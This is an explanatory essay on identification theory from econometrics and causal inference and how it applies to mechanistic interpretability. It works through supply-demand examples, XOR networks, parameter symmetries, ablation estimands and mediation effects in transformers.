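# Identifiability and partial identification of mechanistic explanations of neural networks

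## What does it mean for a claim to be identified?

Identifiability is a concept from statistics and econometrics. A quantity is identified if the available evidence, together with the stated assumptions, leaves only one possible value. If several values remain, the quantity is partially identified, and a researcher can report the set of remaining values or its limits. The concept is relevant to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a neural network produces its outputs by working out what its internal parts do. Researchers in that field make claims about which parts of a network produce a behaviour, which algorithm the network runs and which properties of the input it represents. For any such claim, one can ask whether the experiments behind it rule out every rival claim or only some.

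Economists developed most of the theory of identification. Lewbel (2018), in *The Identification Zoo*, a survey of the term's many meanings, credits the economist Philip Wright with recognising the textbook case in 1915. Figures for pig iron seemed to show buyers demanding more as the price rose. Wright saw that demand had been shifting, so the figures revealed the supply curve instead. In the 1940s, economists at the Cowles Commission, an American research institute, worked out a general theory of the problem. Psychologists had already met the same difficulty when they used factor analysis to try to infer a few hidden abilities from many test scores.

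### Supply and demand

A demand curve gives the quantity that buyers want at each price, and a supply curve gives the quantity that sellers offer. The market settles where the two cross. Koopmans (1949), in *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction*, took both curves to be straight lines with fixed slopes, and let each line shift up or down from one period to the next for reasons the economist does not observe. Suppose, to put numbers on this, that the true lines are

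demand: q = 20 − 1.5p + u

supply: q = 2 + 1.5p + v

where p is the price, q the quantity, and u and v the unobserved shifts, which average zero. The economist sees only a cloud of points, one price and one quantity for each period.

Those points fit any pair of supply and demand slopes. We can draw a line of each slope through every point, which gives each period a supply line and a demand line that cross exactly where the market settled. Data from more periods would not narrow down the slopes, because we can draw such a pair of lines through each new point too.

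Koopmans made the argument algebraic by imagining a prankster who knows the true equations. The prankster adds two-thirds of the demand equation to one-third of the supply equation and presents the sum as the demand equation. With the numbers above, the sum is a line with slope −0.5. A different mixture, two-fifths of demand and three-fifths of supply, gives a false supply line with slope 0.3. Every observation satisfies the true equations, so it also satisfies both false ones. The false lines even slope in the expected directions, down for demand and up for supply. No statistical analysis of prices and quantities could show that they are false, however many observations it used.

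Now suppose the good is a crop, that rain increases the amount farmers supply at any given price, and that rain has no direct effect on how much buyers want. The supply equation becomes q = 2 + 1.5p + 6r + v, where r is rainfall, and the demand equation is unchanged. In wet seasons the supply line shifts while the demand line on average does not, so the equilibrium moves along the demand line. If an extra unit of rain lowers the price by 2 and raises the quantity by 3 in the records, the slope of demand is 3 divided by −2, or −1.5.

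The prankster can no longer pass off a mixture of the supply and demand equations as the demand equation. Mixing in any of the supply equation would add rainfall, which the economist has assumed does not belong in the demand equation. The prankster also cannot treat rainfall as part of the unobserved shift, because the economist has assumed that the shifts are statistically independent of rainfall.

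The same records still don't identify the supply equation. Any supply slope fits them as long as the effect of rain on supply equals 3 plus twice that slope. A slope of 0.5 with a rain effect of 4 fits as well as the true pair, 1.5 and 6. If the economist assumes only that supply slopes upward, the slope could be any positive number and the rain effect any number above 3.

Koopmans described two ways to identify the supply equation. One is to find a variable that shifts demand but not supply, such as consumers' income. The other is to assume that u and v are independent. The unobserved part of a forged supply equation contains some share of u, so it depends on the shift in demand, and only the true supply equation satisfies the assumption. He also pointed out that if rain has no effect on supply, rainfall records add no information and the demand slope is again unidentified.

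### The definitions

Koopmans and Reiersol (1950), in *The Identification of Structural Characteristics*, gave the theory its general form. A *structure* is a complete account of how the observations arise. It consists of the equations, with all their numbers filled in, and the probability distribution of the unobserved variables. A *model* is the set of structures that the researcher regards as possible. Each structure S generates exactly one probability distribution of the observed variables, which they wrote H(y | S). Two structures are *observationally equivalent* if they generate the same distribution. A parameter θ is *identified* in a structure S if θ has the same value in every structure in the model that is observationally equivalent to S.

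The prankster's equations and the true ones are observationally equivalent structures with different demand slopes, so the slope is not identified from prices and quantities. Once rainfall enters only the supply equation, all the equivalent structures have a demand slope of −1.5, so the slope is identified.

Dufour and Hsiao (2008) give an even smaller example in *identification*, an entry in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics. An observed variable has a mean equal to the difference between two unknown numbers, μ1 − μ2. If that mean is 4, the pair could be 5 and 1, 104 and 100, or infinitely many others, so only the difference is identified. Adding the assumption that μ2 is three times μ1 leaves a single pair, −2 and −6. Part of a structure can thus be identified when the rest is not, and a researcher who needs only the difference does not need the extra assumption.

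Lewbel's definition is broader and easier to apply to experiments on neural networks. He uses φ for what could be known from an unlimited amount of the kind of data at hand. It may be a whole probability distribution, a few averages or a set of regression coefficients. The parameter θ is *point identified* if φ and the model together determine it uniquely. The *identified set* contains every value of θ that is observationally equivalent to the true one, so θ is point identified when this set has one member. In the rainfall example, the identified set is the single number −1.5 for the demand slope, all positive numbers for the supply slope, and all numbers above 3 for the effect of rain on supply. *Partial identification* means drawing conclusions from an identified set that has more than one member, usually in the form of bounds.

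For a neural network, φ consists of the results of all the experiments in some class, such as every possible replacement of one component's output. Two hypotheses about the network are observationally equivalent relative to that class if they predict the same result for every experiment in it. A wider class of experiments may distinguish them, so it makes little sense to call a claim identified without naming the class of experiments and the set of rival hypotheses.

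An *identifying assumption* is a restriction that shrinks the identified set and that the data at hand do not test. In the market, the important one is that rain does not affect buyers directly. The records provide only a weak check on this, which is that rain must move price and quantity in opposite directions if demand slopes down. Beyond that, the economist must take the assumption on trust. If rain also kept some shoppers at home and cut the amount demanded by 1 at every price, the same records would imply a slope of −2. An economist who kept the original assumption would get a very precise but wrong estimate of −1.5 from unlimited data.

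Koopmans and Reiersol wrote that "scientific honesty" requires researchers to base a model on prior knowledge of the phenomenon, and possibly on simplicity, rather than on the wish to identify the quantity that interests them.

For models with finitely many parameters, *Identification in Parametric Models* (Rothenberg, 1971) gives a partial way to check identification without comparing all possible structures one by one. It proves that, under weak regularity conditions, a parameter vector is locally identified exactly when its information matrix is nonsingular. *Local* identification requires only that no other parameter value close to the true one be observationally equivalent to it. The information matrix measures how strongly the probability of the data responds to small changes in the parameters. When the matrix is singular, one can move the parameters slightly in some direction without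 a first-order effect on that probability. In the example of the two means, this happens when both are raised by the same amount. A locally identified parameter value can still have equivalent values further away. If the data depend only on the square of a number, 3 is locally identified, but −3 is equivalent to it.

All of these definitions set aside sample size. Koopmans assumed, unrealistically as he said, that the economist could collect unlimited observations, to separate two sources of ignorance. Identification concerns what unlimited data would settle, while estimation concerns how close a researcher can get with the data actually collected. With ten harvests on record, the estimated demand slope might be −1.1 or −1.9, and with ten thousand it would be near −1.5. Without rainfall data, even ten thousand harvests would not determine the slope.

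An identified quantity can still be hard to estimate. If rain barely moved the price, the economist would be dividing by a number close to zero, and estimates would vary widely from sample to sample. Dufour and Hsiao discuss such cases as weak identification.

We must choose what to find out before we face either problem. Heckman and Pinto (2022), in *Causality and Econometrics*, complain that statisticians and computer scientists often mix up three tasks: defining a causal quantity, identifying it and estimating it. The *estimand* is the quantity we want to find, stated before any method of estimating it. In the market example, the estimand is the slope of demand. The identifying argument is that rain shifts only supply. The estimator is a ratio of two averages calculated from the records.

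### Causal models and three levels of question

The slope of demand is a causal quantity because it concerns how much buyers would purchase if the price were different. Computer scientists usually express such quantities in Judea Pearl's vocabulary, which centers on the *structural causal model*. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) defines this model as having four parts: background variables, whose values come from outside the model; internal variables, whose values the model determines; a function for each internal variable, which computes its value from other variables; and a probability distribution over the background variables.

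Their first example has two dice as the background variables and two internal variables, the sum X and the difference Y. If we see that the sum is 2, we know that both dice show 1 and the difference is zero. Suppose instead that someone reports the sum as 2 whatever the dice show. The difference then keeps its original one-sixth probability of being zero. Pearl writes this second operation as do(X = 2). The *do-operator* replaces the function for a variable with a constant and leaves all the other functions alone.

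Seeing a value is thus different from setting it, and Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels accordingly. *Association* questions are about what one variable indicates about another, written P(y | x). *Intervention* questions are about what would happen if someone set a variable, written P(y | do(x)). *Counterfactual* questions are about what would have happened in a particular case if a variable had been different, given what did happen. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) describes intervention questions as typically forward-looking and counterfactual questions as backward-looking.

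Bareinboim and colleagues work through all three levels with an invented drug. A quarter of the population is naturally resistant to a disease. Resistant patients always survive with the drug, and 70% survive without it. Patients without resistance always die with the drug, and 30% survive without it. Doctors give the drug to 90% of people with high blood pressure, which only resistant people have, and to 10% of everyone else.

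At the level of association, the drug looks effective, since 74% of people who take it survive, compared with 32% of those who don't. This is because most of the people who take it are resistant. At the level of intervention, the drug lowers survival, since 25% would survive if everyone took it and 40% would if nobody did. A counterfactual question is how many of the untreated patients who died would have lived with the drug. The model's functions give an answer of about 2%, because nearly all of those patients lacked resistance. No experiment could measure that share directly, because a patient who died untreated can't then be given the drug.

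A researcher who knows every function can calculate the answers to questions at all three levels, but one who has only data often cannot. *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy*, a note on Pearl's scheme, gives the example of a shop owner who wants to know what will happen if they double a price. Past sales records are not enough to predict this, because customers may react to the new price in ways the records do not cover. Bareinboim and colleagues prove more generally that for almost all structural causal models, there is a second model that matches the first on all the lower-level data but differs from it on some higher-level question. Answering that question requires further assumptions.

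In Pearl's tradition, researchers usually express those assumptions as a graph showing which variables directly affect which others, and use a set of rules called the do-calculus to derive what follows. Heckman and Pinto object that these rules leave out many assumptions economists rely on, including ones about the shape of a function and about how unobserved variables vary together. Koopmans's assumption that supply and demand shift independently is of the second kind. The objection applies much more to the do-calculus than to the structural causal model itself, which consists of functions and a probability distribution and can include restrictions on either.

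### A neural network as a causal model

A neural network closely fits the definition of a structural causal model. It consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer and applies a fixed function to the result. The *weights* are numbers set by training that stay the same for every input. An *activation* is the value that a neuron, or a larger component, has for a particular input.

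In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) write out a small network in this form. Its eight input neurons encode four shapes, with two neurons per shape. Each neuron in the first hidden layer computes ReLU(nW), where n is the list of input values, W is a column of weights and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. In causal terms, the neurons are the internal variables, the weighted sums with their ReLUs are the functions, and the input serves as the background variables. Once the input is fixed, nothing is random. An intervention overwrites an activation with a chosen value and recomputes the later layers. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) notes that this corresponds closely to Pearl's do-operator.

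Geiger and colleagues stress that researchers can measure and change every variable in a neural network exactly, unlike in weather, brains or economies. Researchers can also run the network twice on the same input, once unchanged and once with an activation overwritten, whereas a doctor can't observe the same patient both with and without a treatment under identical conditions.

Most language models are *transformers*, networks that read text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next one. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) describes the parts of one such model, GPT-2 small, in a notation close to that of *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021). The model keeps a list of numbers for each token position, called the *residual stream*. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its output to it.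 A final matrix then turns the stream into *logits*, one score for each possible next token, and a higher score means a higher probability.

*Attention heads* are the components that move information between positions. A head computes weights over the current and earlier positions, called its attention pattern, and copies a transformed version of the information there into the stream at the current position. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each. If x is the stream as it enters a layer's attention step, the stream afterwards is x + h1(x) + ... + h12(x), where h1 to h12 are the heads. Because the heads' outputs are added together, an experimenter can alter one without changing the others in that layer. Each layer also contains a block of ordinary neurons called a multilayer perceptron (MLP).

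Wang and colleagues studied these components on *indirect object identification*, now a standard test case. The model reads a sentence that mentions two people, say Mary and John, and then breaks off after "John gave a drink to". It should continue with "Mary", the name that occurs only once. The researchers generated the sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Their main measure was the *logit difference*, the score of the correct name minus the score of the repeated one, averaged over many sentences.

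*Ablation* means replacing a component's activation with zero, an average, or a value from another input to see what changes. Zero is the simplest choice, but Wang and colleagues considered it arbitrary because later components may rely on an activation's usual level as a constant term. They instead used averages over sentences with the same grammar and three unrelated names. Such an average erases which name occurred twice but preserves the grammatical information these sentences share.

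In *activation patching*, which Geiger and colleagues call an interchange intervention, the experimenter runs the network on a source input, records a component's activation, and then runs the network on a base input with that component fixed at the recorded value. If the source sentence swaps the roles of Mary and John, and patching one head makes the model answer "John" instead of "Mary", then the head's output caused the change for that pair of sentences. *Path patching* is a narrower version that changes a component's output only along chosen routes to later components.

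These operations give the word *circuit* a precise meaning. Wang and colleagues represent the network as a graph, with components as nodes and their interactions as edges. A circuit is a part of this graph responsible for some behaviour. To see what a proposed circuit does by itself, the experimenter ablates everything outside it and reads the logits. The circuit is *faithful* if what remains reproduces the full network's behaviour on the task within a stated tolerance. Wang and colleagues also call a circuit *complete* if it contains all the nodes the network uses for the task, and *minimal* if it contains no irrelevant ones.

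In these terms, a claim such as "this circuit produces the behaviour" has the same form as a claim about a demand curve. The candidate circuits correspond to Koopmans and Reiersol's structures, and the results of ablation and patching experiments to the prices and quantities. The claim is identified if exactly one candidate is consistent with all the results that experiments of the chosen kind could give. A high faithfulness score for one circuit does not establish this, because other circuits might score just as high.

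## If every weight is known, what is left to identify?

An economist has to infer supply and demand curves from records of prices and quantities, whereas a researcher studying a neural network can read its weights, record every activation and rerun it as often as they like. A natural objection is that identification is a problem for the economist but not for this researcher, because a network has nothing hidden to infer.

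Much of this objection is right. Geiger and colleagues agree that researchers already know every causal fact about a network at the level of weights and activations. In most sciences, people intervene on a system to learn which variables affect which. But Bleher points out in *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) that intervening on single neurons in a network only reproduces the wiring diagram, which the researcher already has.

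Full access also answers counterfactual questions about single prompts. To find out how GPT-2 small would have completed a sentence if one attention head had output zero, we run the sentence again with that head's output set to zero. (Someone who can record only some of a network's units is closer to the economist's position.)

A claim about one component and one prompt therefore needs no theory of identification. But researchers usually want to make broader claims, such as that an attention head copies names or that a group of neurons represents whether a statement is true. For Geiger and colleagues, the crucial question is when a simple algorithm counts as a faithful interpretation of low-level details that we know but don't understand.

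### Two networks that compute XOR

Exclusive or (XOR) is a function of two binary inputs, A and B, that equals 1 when exactly one of them is 1 and 0 otherwise. Here are two networks that compute it, each with two hidden units, h1 and h2. A hidden unit outputs 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold and 0 if not.

Network 1: h1 = 1 if A + B > 0.5 (A or B); h2 = 1 if A + B > 1.5 (A and B); output = h1 − h2

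Network 2: h1 = 1 if A − B > 0.5 (A and not B); h2 = 1 if B − A > 0.5 (B and not A); output = h1 + h2

| Input (A, B) | Output of either network | Network 1 with h1 = 0 | Network 2 with h1 = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The networks agree on all four inputs, so we can't tell from their outputs which one we have. Setting the first hidden unit to 0 separates them at (0, 1), where network 1 outputs 0 and network 2 outputs 1. The same ablation at (1, 0) does not separate them, because both outputs fall from 1 to 0. A researcher who tried only that input would find a real causal effect that fits two different accounts of what the unit does. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) warn more generally that an intervention can show that a component matters without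 showing what role it plays.

If we could read the weights, we would know which network we have without any experiment, but we still would not know how to describe it. In network 1, for example, we can define two new variables, the sum h1 + h2 and the difference h1 − h2. The sum is the number of inputs that equal 1, and the difference is XOR. In the original description, the hidden layer computes OR and AND, and the output unit combines them into XOR. In the new description, the hidden layer computes XOR, along with a count that the output unit ignores, and the output unit only copies XOR. Both descriptions are exactly true of the same weights, but they place the XOR computation in different layers.

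### What full access leaves open

*Which variables to use.* Network 1 applies a threshold to each unit separately, which is a reason to describe it by its individual units. There is no such reason to describe a transformer's residual stream by its individual coordinates. *ARO* (2026), a paper on training methods for large models, shows that rotating the stream, together with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, leaves the model's function exactly unchanged. This works in models that use RMSNorm, which divides a vector by its overall size, because a rotation doesn't change that size. A claim that one coordinate of the stream stands for some property therefore depends on a choice of axes that the function does not determine.

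The same difficulty affects the properties themselves. Bleher gives the example of a neuron that computes ReLU(x) from a point (x, y). If the properties that matter are the signs of x and y, this neuron responds to one property, while a neuron that computes ReLU(x + y) mixes two. If we rotate the axes, the same weights allow the opposite reading. Hu and colleagues recommend treating the choice of neurons, features or circuits as itself a hypothesis. They cite work on the prefrontal cortex in which researchers could still decode task variables from a population of neurons after excluding all the individually selective ones.

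*How activations map to the variables.* Suppose we describe network 1 by its count of ones. We then need an alignment map, a function that translates activations into values of that variable. Both h1 + h2 and h1 + h1h2 work. They agree whenever the network runs normally, because (h1, h2) is then always (0, 0), (1, 0) or (1, 1). They disagree at (0, 1), which no input produces. Larger networks allow many more maps, and there is little agreement on what would make one correct. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, observe that the field has no precise notion of a valid interpretation. They propose treating two interpretations as equivalent when all their possible implementations are equivalent.

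The effect of turning off a neuron also depends on which replacement values we allow. Setting h1 to 0 in network 1 at input (1, 1) produces that impossible pair, and the output is −1, which is not a truth value. Bleher objects to zeroing neurons because it produces activations that no input could cause, so the result may reflect how the network behaves in a state it never normally reaches. Bleher instead changes the input in small steps until the chosen neurons turn off, and lets the other activations change with the input. In network 1, the only input that turns off OR is (0, 0), which also turns off AND, and the output is 0, the same as before the change. So turning off OR at (1, 1) lowers the output by 1 under the first method and leaves it unchanged under the second. Both results are exact, and we can't determine from the weights which one answers our question. Bleher's method avoids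 impossible states but changes several units at once.

Even when every weight is known, we still have to identify what happens on prompts nobody has tested. We can check an XOR network on every possible input, but GPT-2 small has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so there are roughly 10^47 possible prompts of just ten tokens. The weights determine what an ablation would do on each of them, but in practice we only have results for the prompts someone ran. Any claim about the rest assumes that they resemble the ones tested.

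### Different weights, same function

Rotating the residual stream is one of many ways to change a network's weights without changing its function. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys these changes, called symmetries. We can reorder the units in a hidden layer, as long as each unit keeps its incoming and outgoing weights. For a ReLU unit, we can also multiply the incoming weights by any positive number and divide the outgoing weights by the same number. For a tanh unit, we can flip the sign of both sets of weights, because tanh(−x) = −tanh(x).

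Reordering and rescaling matter little for most claims about circuits, because they change only the labels of the units and the scale of their activations, but they do matter for some experiments. Network 2 also works if h1 is ReLU(A − B). Multiplying that unit's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 raises its activation at (1, 0) from 1 to 10 but leaves its contribution to the output at 1. Setting the unit to 0, or patching in its activation from another input, has the same effect before and after the rescaling. Setting it to 1 has a different effect, because the unit then contributes 1 to the output in the original network and 0.1 in the rescaled one.

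Measurements based on gradients have a more serious problem. A gradient is the rate at which a model's error changes as we adjust its weights, and engineers often use its size to judge which components matter. An attention head computes how much weight to give each token by multiplying two vectors, a query and a key, so we can multiply its query weights by a number c and divide its key weights by c without changing any output. This divides the query gradients by c and multiplies the key gradients by c. Kim (2026) proves in *Same Function, Different Gradients* that we can produce any ranking of the heads by choosing a suitable c for each one, provided that none of the gradients involved is zero.

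Kim then compared rankings from equivalent sets of weights in trained text classifiers. In the median case, two rankings shared only one of their top three heads. In the most extreme case, Kim used each of two such rankings to choose 22 heads to remove from a sentiment classifier. The two selections differed in only four heads, but one pruned model was 95% accurate and the other 51%, about the level of guessing. Kim calls this "a failure of identifiability, not of measurement precision". Ranking heads by the effect of ablating them removed the discrepancy.

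### Recovering weights from behaviour

Mathematicians have also studied the reverse problem of whether a network's outputs determine its weights. They call a set of weights identifiable if every other set that gives the same function differs from it only by reordering and positive rescaling of neurons. *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) gives conditions under which two ReLU networks that agree on a set of inputs must have the same weights, up to such reordering and rescaling.

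Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, prove the much more general result that any ReLU network design with at least two inputs and at least two units in every hidden layer has a region of weight settings that are all identifiable. It follows that the number of independent ways to vary the function is the number of parameters minus the number of hidden units, because each hidden unit can be rescaled without changing the function. A network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output has nine parameters, including biases (constants added to the weighted sums), and seven independent ways to vary its function.

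The theorem does not establish that training leads to this region. Grillo and Montúfar also construct networks that have no removable units but whose weights can still change continuously, in ways other than rescaling, without changing the function. The absence of removable units therefore doesn't guarantee that a network's weights are identifiable.

Where these results apply, a network's outputs determine its weights, and therefore the result of every intervention on its units, up to labels and scale. The two XOR networks are consistent with this because their outputs match only on the four binary inputs. On the input (0.6, 0.6), network 1 outputs 1 and network 2 outputs 0. The theorems rely on outputs over a continuous range of inputs, whereas a language model receives a sequence of discrete tokens. They also concern plain ReLU networks rather than transformers.

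These results solve the problem of recovering a network's weights, but most interpretability researchers already have the weights. Someone who knew every weight of network 1 would still have to choose whether to describe its hidden layer as computing OR and AND, or a count and XOR.

### Estimand, intervention class and equivalence class

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that a claim about a network's internals is incomplete until it specifies the estimand, the *intervention class* and the *equivalence class*. The intervention class is the set of manipulations that the evidence draws on, and the equivalence class is the set of hypotheses that are observationally equivalent under those manipulations.

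For the two XOR networks, let the estimand be the output at (0, 1) with the first hidden unit set to 0. If the intervention class contains only changes to the four binary inputs, both networks are in the same equivalence class. The estimand is 0 in one and 1 in the other, so it is not identified. If we add ablations of the first hidden unit to the intervention class, the networks are in separate equivalence classes and the estimand is identified.

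Joshi and colleagues apply the scheme to a chatbot's refusal of harmful requests. If a simple classifier can predict refusal from a layer's activations, this shows only that the layer contains information about refusal. If replacing those activations changes how often the model refuses, this shows a causal effect under the conditions tested. It does not show that the researchers have found *the* mechanism of refusal, or that the effect will persist when users find new ways around the model's safeguards. Researchers in causal inference call the question of when a result carries over to new conditions *transportability*. Joshi and colleagues point to results that failed to carry over, including edits to a model's knowledge that revert when someone paraphrases the question.

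They require a unique answer only for some purposes. Knowing a representation up to stretching, rotation and shifts is enough to separate two categories with a straight boundary. They suggest that steering a model towards a concept may only require knowing which subspace contains it. Editing a single fact requires knowing the individual elements.

The framework is useful mainly because it makes a vague claim specific enough to be wrong. Researchers still have to decide which estimand is worth knowing. For example, the two ways of turning off OR at (1, 1) are different estimands. Both are identified, and the choice between them depends on what the researcher wants to explain.

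### Are counterfactual claims unverifiable?

Joshi and colleagues also write that counterfactual claims remain "largely unverifiable without controlled supervision". They mean claims about what a model would have output for the same prompt under an unobserved intervention. Their statement is hard to reconcile with the fact that anyone with the weights can rerun the prompt and perform the intervention.

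Joshi and colleagues give the example of a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". They ask what it would have output if the activations in layer 5 had taken the values they take for "The Colosseum is in". Pearl's procedure for answering such questions has three steps. *Abduction* infers the background variables from what actually happened. *Action* sets the chosen variable to its new value. *Prediction* recomputes everything downstream, with the background variables held at the inferred values. Joshi and colleagues say that activation patching performs only the second step and lacks the structural model needed for the other two.

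Counterfactuals about the activations of a deterministic network can be computed exactly. The background variables are the prompt, which the researcher already knows, and the structural model is the network itself. Running the Eiffel Tower prompt with the Colosseum activations in layer 5 therefore completes all three steps of the calculation and produces the counterfactual output. Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, reports that everyone accepts this reasoning for changes to the prompt of a deterministic model. The same reasoning applies to changes in an activation.

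Counterfactuals are less simple when the model picks its words at random, as chatbots usually do. Suppose a model answers "yes" to a question with probability 60%, and to a reworded version with probability 40%. If it has just said "yes" to the original, how likely is it that it would have said "yes" to the reworded version? Beckers argues that knowing the first answer doesn't help predict the second, so the probability is still 40%, and we can simulate the counterfactual by running the reworded prompt.

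Other researchers, whom Beckers criticises, instead treat the randomness as a background variable that stays fixed when the prompt changes. The counterfactual probability then depends on how the program samples. If the program draws a number between 0 and 1 and outputs "yes" whenever the number is below the probability of "yes", the counterfactual probability is 0.4 divided by 0.6, or 67%. If it always assigns the lower part of the range to the more likely answer, the counterfactual probability is zero. On any given prompt, the two programs output "yes" equally often, so no number of ordinary runs could distinguish them. Most interpretability experiments avoid the issue by measuring logits, which the network computes before any sampling.

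Joshi and colleagues' argument is much stronger when the variable is a concept. Suppose we ask what the model would have output if it had represented the landmark as being in Italy. The Colosseum activations may differ from the Eiffel Tower ones in many other ways, such as the landmark's name, age and purpose. If patching them in makes the model answer "Rome", any of these differences could be responsible. We could patch only the part we believe represents location, but the result answers the question only if that belief is correct. Two researchers with different alignment maps would patch different parts, and each could calculate the consequences exactly. Rerunning the network would confirm both calculations, but it wouldn't show which patch had changed only the location.

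## What does an ablation or patching experiment identify?

An ablation or patching experiment gives an exact result for each prompt tested, but that result depends on the replacement value. Researchers use several kinds of replacement value, and each defines a different estimand.

Let A(x) be the component's activation on prompt x, and let Y(x; a) be the output, such as a logit difference, when the network runs on x with that activation set to a. Y(x) is the output without intervention, E is the average over a set of prompts, and x′ is another prompt drawn at random from the same set.

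- *Zero ablation:* E[Y(x; 0) − Y(x)]
- *Mean ablation:* E[Y(x; Ā) − Y(x)], where Ā is the average of A(x′)
- *Resampling ablation:* E[Y(x; A(x′)) − Y(x)]
- *Patching from a chosen source s:* Y(x; A(s)) − Y(x), or its average over chosen pairs of prompts

Suppose a component's activation is 3 on true statements and 1 on false ones, the dataset contains equal numbers of each, and the later layers square the activation. The normal output is then 9 on true statements and 1 on false ones.

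| Replacement value | New output | Average change | Average squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −5 | 41 |
| Mean (2) | 4 | −1 | 17 |
| Resampled (1 or 3) | 1 or 9 | 0 | 32 |
| Best constant (√5) | 5 | 0 | 16 |

More prompts would not make these numbers agree, because each one is already exact. Zero ablation removes the whole activation, including whatever is the same on every prompt. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that mean and resampling ablation remove only the information that varies across the chosen prompts. The set of prompts is therefore part of the estimand. For example, if the set contained only true statements, both would leave the output at 9, while zero ablation would still lower it to 0.

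Zero is not a neutral value either. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) puts replacement values on a common scale for pairs of prompts with opposite answers. A dose of 1 leaves the activation unchanged, 0 sets it halfway between the two prompts' activations, and −1 sets it to the other prompt's activation. In the example, zeroing the activation is a dose of −2 on a true statement, which more than reverses the original signal, and a dose of 2 on a false statement, which exaggerates it.

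*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) relies on zero ablation and repeats its main experiments with mean ablation to see whether the findings depend on the method. The two methods measure different quantities, so a finding they agree on holds for both quantities, but they can also disagree without either being wrong.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, argue that one kind of ablation is canonical. They ask how well the model could have done on a task without the component. A replacement value can do harm by deleting information about the prompt or by giving the later layers false information, for example by making one prompt look like another. Li and Janson call the second effect *spoofing*. To minimise it, they use the constant that changes the model's outputs least, as measured by average loss, and they prove that no replacement chosen independently of the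 prompt does less damage. In the table, that constant is √5.

For the median component on indirect object identification, ablating with this constant did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 33% as much as mean ablation and 18% as much as resampling. So most of the damage measured with the older methods on this task was what Li and Janson call spoofing. Their argument settles which ablation to use for their question, but patching from a sentence with other names is a more direct way to find out whether a head carries the name that occurs twice.

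### Direct and indirect effects

Changing a prompt can affect the output through a particular component or by other routes. Let b be a base prompt and s a source prompt. Mediation analysis, the part of causal inference that deals with such routes, defines three effects of switching from b to s:

- *Total effect:* Y(s; A(s)) − Y(b; A(b))
- *Natural direct effect:* Y(s; A(b)) − Y(b; A(b))
- *Natural indirect effect:* Y(b; A(s)) − Y(b; A(b))

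The direct effect is the change in the model's output when the prompt changes but the component keeps its base activation. The indirect effect is the change in output when only the component's activation changes, which is the same operation as activation patching. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) used these definitions to measure how much of a language model's gender bias flows through particular neurons and attention heads.

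Suppose the source sentence swaps the roles of Mary and John, and that four runs give these logit differences in favour of "Mary":

| Prompt | Head's activation from base | Head's activation from source |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 3 | 1 |
| Source | −2 | −3 |

The total effect is −6, the natural direct effect is −5 and the natural indirect effect is −2. The last two don't add up to the total because the head matters more in the base sentence than in the source sentence. *Testing Pre-trained Language Models' Understanding of Distributivity via Causal Mediation Analysis* (2022) notes that they are only guaranteed to add up in linear models. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), a textbook, defines the indirect effect with the treatment switched on, which here means Y(s; A(s)) − Y(s; A(b)), or −1. This version and the direct effect always add up to the total. Researchers could thus correctly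 report the same head's contribution as −2 or −1, depending on which estimand they chose.

In medicine, the natural effects are much harder to learn. Suppose a drug works partly by changing blood pressure. The natural direct effect depends on how patients would do on the drug if their blood pressure were what it would have been without the drug. The textbook calls this hypothetical outcome a cross-world counterfactual, because it combines taking the drug with the blood pressure the same patient would have had without it.

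Even a trial that could set blood pressure would not identify the share of patients who would recover on the drug if their pressure stayed at the level it would have without the drug. Suppose that this no-drug level is low for half of patients and high for the rest, and that the recovery rate on the drug is 50% at either level doctors set. If each patient on the drug recovers only at their own no-drug level, the share is 100%. If each recovers only at the other level, it is 0%. Both possibilities predict the same trial results, so the identified set runs from 0 to 100%. Assuming that patients' no-drug level is independent of the level at which they recover on the drug gives 50%, but no trial can test that assumption, because none can observe both in the same patient.

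Such a trial could estimate what *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) calls a *controlled* direct effect, which compares drug and no drug with blood pressure fixed at one level for everyone. In a network, we can also compute the natural effects, without assuming independence, by rerunning either prompt with the component's activation from the other.

### Necessary and sufficient components

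When both inputs to an OR gate are on, turning off either one changes nothing, because the other keeps the output on. Each input is therefore sufficient for the output but not necessary. In an AND gate with both inputs on, turning off either one turns off the output, so each is necessary but not sufficient.

Ablating one component at a time in a working network tests for necessity. A researcher who did this to the OR gate would conclude that neither input matters. To test for sufficiency, we start with both inputs off and turn one on, which turns on the OR gate but not the AND gate. The equivalent in a network is to patch an activation from a prompt that produces the behaviour into one that doesn't. We can run both tests on any prompt, whereas researchers with population data alone can usually only bound the probability that a cause is necessary and sufficient.

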